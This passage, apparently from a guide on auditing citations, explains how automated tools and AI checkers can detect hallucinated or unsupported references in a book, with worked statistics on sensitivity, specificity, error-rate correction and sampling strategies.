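They flagged a reference if no title in the databases scored at least 0.9. Suppose a database lists Vossler's book under its full title, *Salt and Herring: A History of Harlewick*, and the footnote leaves out the subtitle. The footnote is missing 24 of the full title's 40 characters, so the similarity is 0.40 and the tool flags a real book. But an invented work called *Silt and Herring* would differ from *Salt and Herring* by one character in 16. If the database had the short title, the similarity would be 0.94 and the tool would accept the invented work.

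Sakai and colleagues applied this method to 17,842 papers from conferences on language technology. It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, and when they checked these papers by hand, only 295 had a reference that they judged to be hallucinated. The number of flags in a paper made a big difference:

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed hallucination |
|---|---|---|
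| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 77% |

A single flag usually came from a scanning or parsing error, which rarely happens several times in one paper. But about two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flags, so an editor who ignored papers with so few flags would have missed most of the affected ones. The thresholds don't apply to a book with 600 notes, where a few parsing errors are almost inevitable, but a cluster of flags in one chapter would still be a reason to check that chapter first.

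Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) had a similar experience when they checked 113,588 references from computing education research for *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference. Automated matching and a first round of manual sorting left 464 suspicious references. The researchers searched for each by hand and classed 30 of them, about one in fifteen, as hallucinated.

Many of the other suspicious references contained errors, such as a missing co-author, but the researchers counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained verifiably made-up information. In an earlier step, they had sorted 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's database. In the largest group, 229 references were fine in the printed paper but differed in the database's copy. For example, the database had turned the name Chesñevar into "Ches nevar". Another 188 were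 acceptable variants.

Of the 30 hallucinated references, 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors. A tool that searches only for titles would accept all 17.

### What the tools miss, and what they flag by mistake

In their July 2026 review, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these, 33 had problems, ranging from a wrong publication status to a work that nobody could trace. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. Sensitivity is the share of bad references that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of sound ones that it accepts.

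| Tool | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 49% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 52% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 61% |
| HalRef | 73% | 25% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 72% |

RefChecker missed one bad reference but flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalRef flagged sound references about as often as bad ones, so its flags did not help identify the bad ones in this test. This may be because it is designed for papers in the layout of one group of conferences. All the references came from three documents, so the tools could easily rank differently on other material.

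Badalova and Mayr conclude that nobody should treat a tool's output as a final decision. The tools misread references in PDF files, depend on incomplete databases and sometimes contradict each other. Using several tools helps less than it might seem, because four of the five search Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Four flags on a pamphlet missing from all three databases would be hardly more informative than one. Since databases list few old books and pamphlets, a history of a small port would probably produce more false alarms than a scientific paper. None of the five tools tests whether a source supports the text.

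A language model can also judge references, with or without a database. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a test of 2,526 references, some genuine and some with faults of 14 kinds, from invented works to real papers with swapped authors. The table shows some results from part of this test and applies them to two versions of the Harlewick book. One version has 6 faulty references, and the other has 78, the upper end of the earlier estimate for fabrications in a book written by a research agent.

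| Checker | Bad references flagged | Sound references flagged | Flags if 6 of 600 are bad | Flags if 78 of 600 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory | 48% | 5% | 33, of which 3 correct | 63, of which 37 correct |
| Claude Opus 4.7 from memory | 91% | 15% | 97, of which 5 correct | 151, of which 71 correct |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 290, of which 6 correct | 325, of which 75 correct |
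| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 28, of which 6 correct | 97, of which 77 correct |

When bad references are rare, most flags are false even with a good checker, because there are so many sound references it could wrongly flag. Following up GPT-5.1's 290 flags at five minutes each would take 24 hours, about half as long as checking all 600 references by hand. Database access did not solve the problem of false flags, because GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference as soon as one search returned nothing. Without databases, most models too often flagged papers that had appeared after their training data ended.

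The last row shows a better arrangement, in which a program with fixed rules settles the clear cases and only the uncertain ones go to a language model. But Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they present this result as an upper limit on what to expect. The genuine references were also mostly papers from large machine-learning conferences, which databases cover very well.

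It helps if a tool can mark a reference as uncertain. The service that Smith and colleagues used has a separate category for references that a person needs to check. When people reviewed 301 of its verdicts, they disagreed with 17. All 17 were for real papers that the service had failed to confirm, and 14 of those were in the category for human review, so a person who checked only that category would have corrected most of the errors.

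### Can an AI judge whether a source supports a statement?

An AI checker can attempt the support check only if it can open the source. In a test recorded by Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, a program tried to load the web pages cited for 251 statements and succeeded for 192, or about three-quarters. Most of the failures were sites that blocked the program, though a person with a browser might well have been able to read them. A checker may also be unable to open books and paywalled articles. In the Harlewick book, an AI checker without library access could read at most the 360 free sources.

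An AI system's accuracy in judging the sources it can read depends on the task. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and an AI checked 70 medical claims against quotations meant to support them. The AI agreed with one person on 91% of the pairs and with the other on 89%. The two people agreed with each other on 91%, so the AI did about as well as a second human checker. But each claim came with its quotation, so the AI didn't have to search a long text for the right passage. Storing the supporting passage with each note would give an AI checker the same advantage.

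Legal answers were harder to audit. The program in *GANDR* gave each claim one of four verdicts, and two people with legal training judged the same claims. The people also questioned about 80% of the claims the program flagged, and the program caught 87.5% of the claims they questioned. But its verdict matched theirs exactly only 46% of the time, and its "miscited" label was right in 15 of 35 cases. The flags were therefore useful, but a person would still have had to decide what was wrong with each flagged claim. The researchers sampled equal numbers of each verdict, so the 80% and 87.5% figures would be different in an ordinary text.

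Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested AI judges on deliberate errors. They generated a report on 25 subjects, from calculus to Antarctic penguins, and corrupted about 60% of its claims. One altered claim called the Taylor series a finite sum and cited a textbook that defines it as infinite. The source is relevant but does not support the claim, a failure that Onweller and colleagues often found in unaltered reports. Six models labelled the 624 claim-source pairs, and a person reviewed all the labels and settled the disagreements.

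Eight AI judges then scored the same pairs. On support, their agreement with the final labels ranged from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.70, and the differences in their accuracy could have been due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest but cost about 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest model, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5-mini reached 0.65 and cost about twice as much as the cheapest. A cheap model may therefore be good enough for a first pass over a book.

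However, some judges accepted more bad citations, while others rejected more good ones, so two AI checkers of similar accuracy could report quite different error rates for the same book. Verdicts on hard cases were also much less reliable than average. Where the six labelling models had disagreed about whether a source supported a claim, each matched the person's decision only 43% to 67% of the time.

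### Correcting the error rate

An AI checker that flags 20% of the notes has not shown that 20% are bad. If its sensitivity and specificity are known, the true rate can be worked out. The flagged notes consist of the bad notes it caught and the sound notes it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

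If the checker flags 20% of notes, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the true rate of bad notes is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5%. In the Harlewick book, the checker would have flagged 120 notes, but only 75 would be bad. It would have caught about 67 of those and missed about 8, and the other 53 or so flags would be false alarms.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. This table keeps the flagged share at 20% and the sensitivity at 0.9:

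| Specificity | True rate | Bad notes out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 17.6% | 106 |
| 0.90 | 12.5% | 75 |
| 0.85 | 6.7% | 40 |
| 0.80 | 0% | 0 |

At a specificity of 0.80, false alarms alone would account for every flag. If the formula gives a negative rate, either the assumed specificity is too low for this book or the result is due to chance. Changing the sensitivity has less effect here. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 would raise the estimate from 12.5% to 14.3%.

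A checker is useless if its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because it then flags bad and sound notes at the same rate and the formula divides by zero. HalRef's two values add up to 0.98 in the test by Badalova and Mayr, so no correction could have made its results usable.

The two values have to come from notes like those in the book itself, because values from a published test may not hold for a different kind of book. A tool that accepts 95% of recent machine-learning papers may accept far fewer local histories.

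### Estimating what the checker missed

One way to measure sensitivity is to plant errors. A person verifies some notes as sound, then copies the book and introduces one error into each of, say, 40 of those notes or the sentences they support. The errors should resemble the likely real ones, such as replacing a cited work with an invented one, swapping the source for another on the same subject that lacks the statement, or changing "rejected" to "approved" in the text. The AI then checks the copy without any hint that it contains planted errors.

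If the checker finds 32 of the 40 altered notes, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% range of about 65% to 90%. Suppose it also flags 50 real errors in the Harlewick book, and a person confirms them all. At 80% sensitivity, the book would have about 62 bad notes (50 ÷ 0.8), so the checker would have missed about 12. To measure specificity, the person leaves another 40 verified notes unchanged and counts how many the checker flags.

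This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Kim and colleagues note that real hallucinated references usually have several faults, while most of those they made by altering genuine references have only one. Such planted errors could make a checker look worse than it is. Crude errors, such as a tax rise in the year 3674, would make it look better. The mix of errors also matters, because a checker may find nearly all invented works but only half of the subtle misreadings. Sensitivity is therefore better calculated separately for each type of error.

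Another method compares two checkers. Suppose one finds 30 confirmed errors and the other finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second checker found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the errors in the book, its 24 errors suggest a total of 24 ÷ 0.6, or 40:

total errors = errors found by A × errors found by B ÷ errors found by both = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the two found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about four would remain. A person has to confirm the errors before anyone applies the formula, because false alarms on either list would distort the estimate.

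The estimate assumes that an error the first checker misses is no harder for the second to find. With two AI systems, this is rarely true. Both may lack access to the same monographs, search the same databases or accept a page because it has the right keywords. Suppose the Harlewick book really has 60 bad notes, 20 of which cite paid sources that neither system can open. The two systems could find 30 and 24 of the other 40, with 18 in common, and the formula would again give 40. The estimate would leave out all 20 errors in the paid sources, and the two lists would not show that any were missing.

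The estimate can instead be too high if the checkers specialise. If one looks mainly at dates and the other at quotations, they will find few of the same errors. Both should therefore check the same notes for the same faults. Pairing an AI system with a person who has library access is safer than pairing two AI systems, because an AI and a person are less likely to miss the same errors. Krakowski suggests having a second AI automatically recheck everything the first has analysed. That would probably catch more errors, but agreement between the two AIs would still be weak evidence that none are left.

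### Dividing the work between AI and people

An AI can sensibly check every note while people check random samples of the notes it flagged and the notes it passed. From these samples, people can estimate how many flags are false and how many errors the AI missed. This measures the AI's performance on the book itself, so they don't need to know the AI's sensitivity and specificity in advance.

*One note in three* (2026), a medical audit, used a similar approach to examine notes by AI scribes, programs that write up a doctor's conversation with a patient. Language models searched the notes for errors and verified the findings, each supported by quotations. Clinicians then judged samples of the findings without knowing the models' verdicts. They upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings in one sample and 12 of 12 in another, and agreed with all 13 rejections they saw. Because they saw only 13 rejections,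 up to about a fifth of all rejections could still have been wrong.

For the Harlewick book, the AI could sort the notes into three groups. Suppose it passes 270 of the 360 notes with free sources and flags 90, while the 240 notes with paid sources stay unread. A person then checks 30 flagged and 45 passed notes:

| Group | Notes | Checked by a person | Bad | Estimated bad notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
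| Flagged by the AI | 90 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Passed by the AI | 270 | 45 | 3 | 18 |
| Both groups | 360 | 75 | 23 | 78 |

The estimated error rate for the readable notes is 78 in 360, or 22%. At half an hour per note, the person needs about 38 hours, instead of the 180 hours it would take to check all 360. The person still has to sample the 240 unread notes separately.

The AI should fill in the same record sheet as a human checker, quoting both the book and the source. An ordinary text search can then check whether the quoted words appear in each. That check would have exposed ChatGPT's complaint about the Fourth Amendment in seconds.

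As with two human checkers, the person should judge each note before seeing the AI's verdict, with flagged and passed notes in random order. Otherwise they could easily skim the notes the AI has passed. But people overlook errors too. *One note in three* cites a study by a company in the field in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written clinical notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The company may have had an interest in that result, but it still makes sense to show the person the AI's evidence after their blind verdict and let them check the note again.

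A reader with only a few hours can use the AI to decide which sources to read. Dan McKinley, who wanted to check a book that cites more than 90 academic papers, planned to have a language model score each paper on its trustworthiness and how well it supported the text, then rank the papers by their combined scores. He did not trust the model to give the final verdicts. Reading the lowest-ranked papers first is an efficient way to find errors, but the results can't be used to estimate the book's error rate because those papers were chosen for looking suspicious.

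An author who wants to repair the book needs a person to check all 90 flagged notes, not just 30. Checking those and the 45 passed notes takes about 68 hours and finds around 63 of the estimated 78 bad notes. The other 15 or so are among the 225 passed notes that nobody has read. That estimate is based on only three failures, so there could be as few as 3 or as many as 45. Finding them would take another 113 hours, for a total of 180, the same as an audit without AI.
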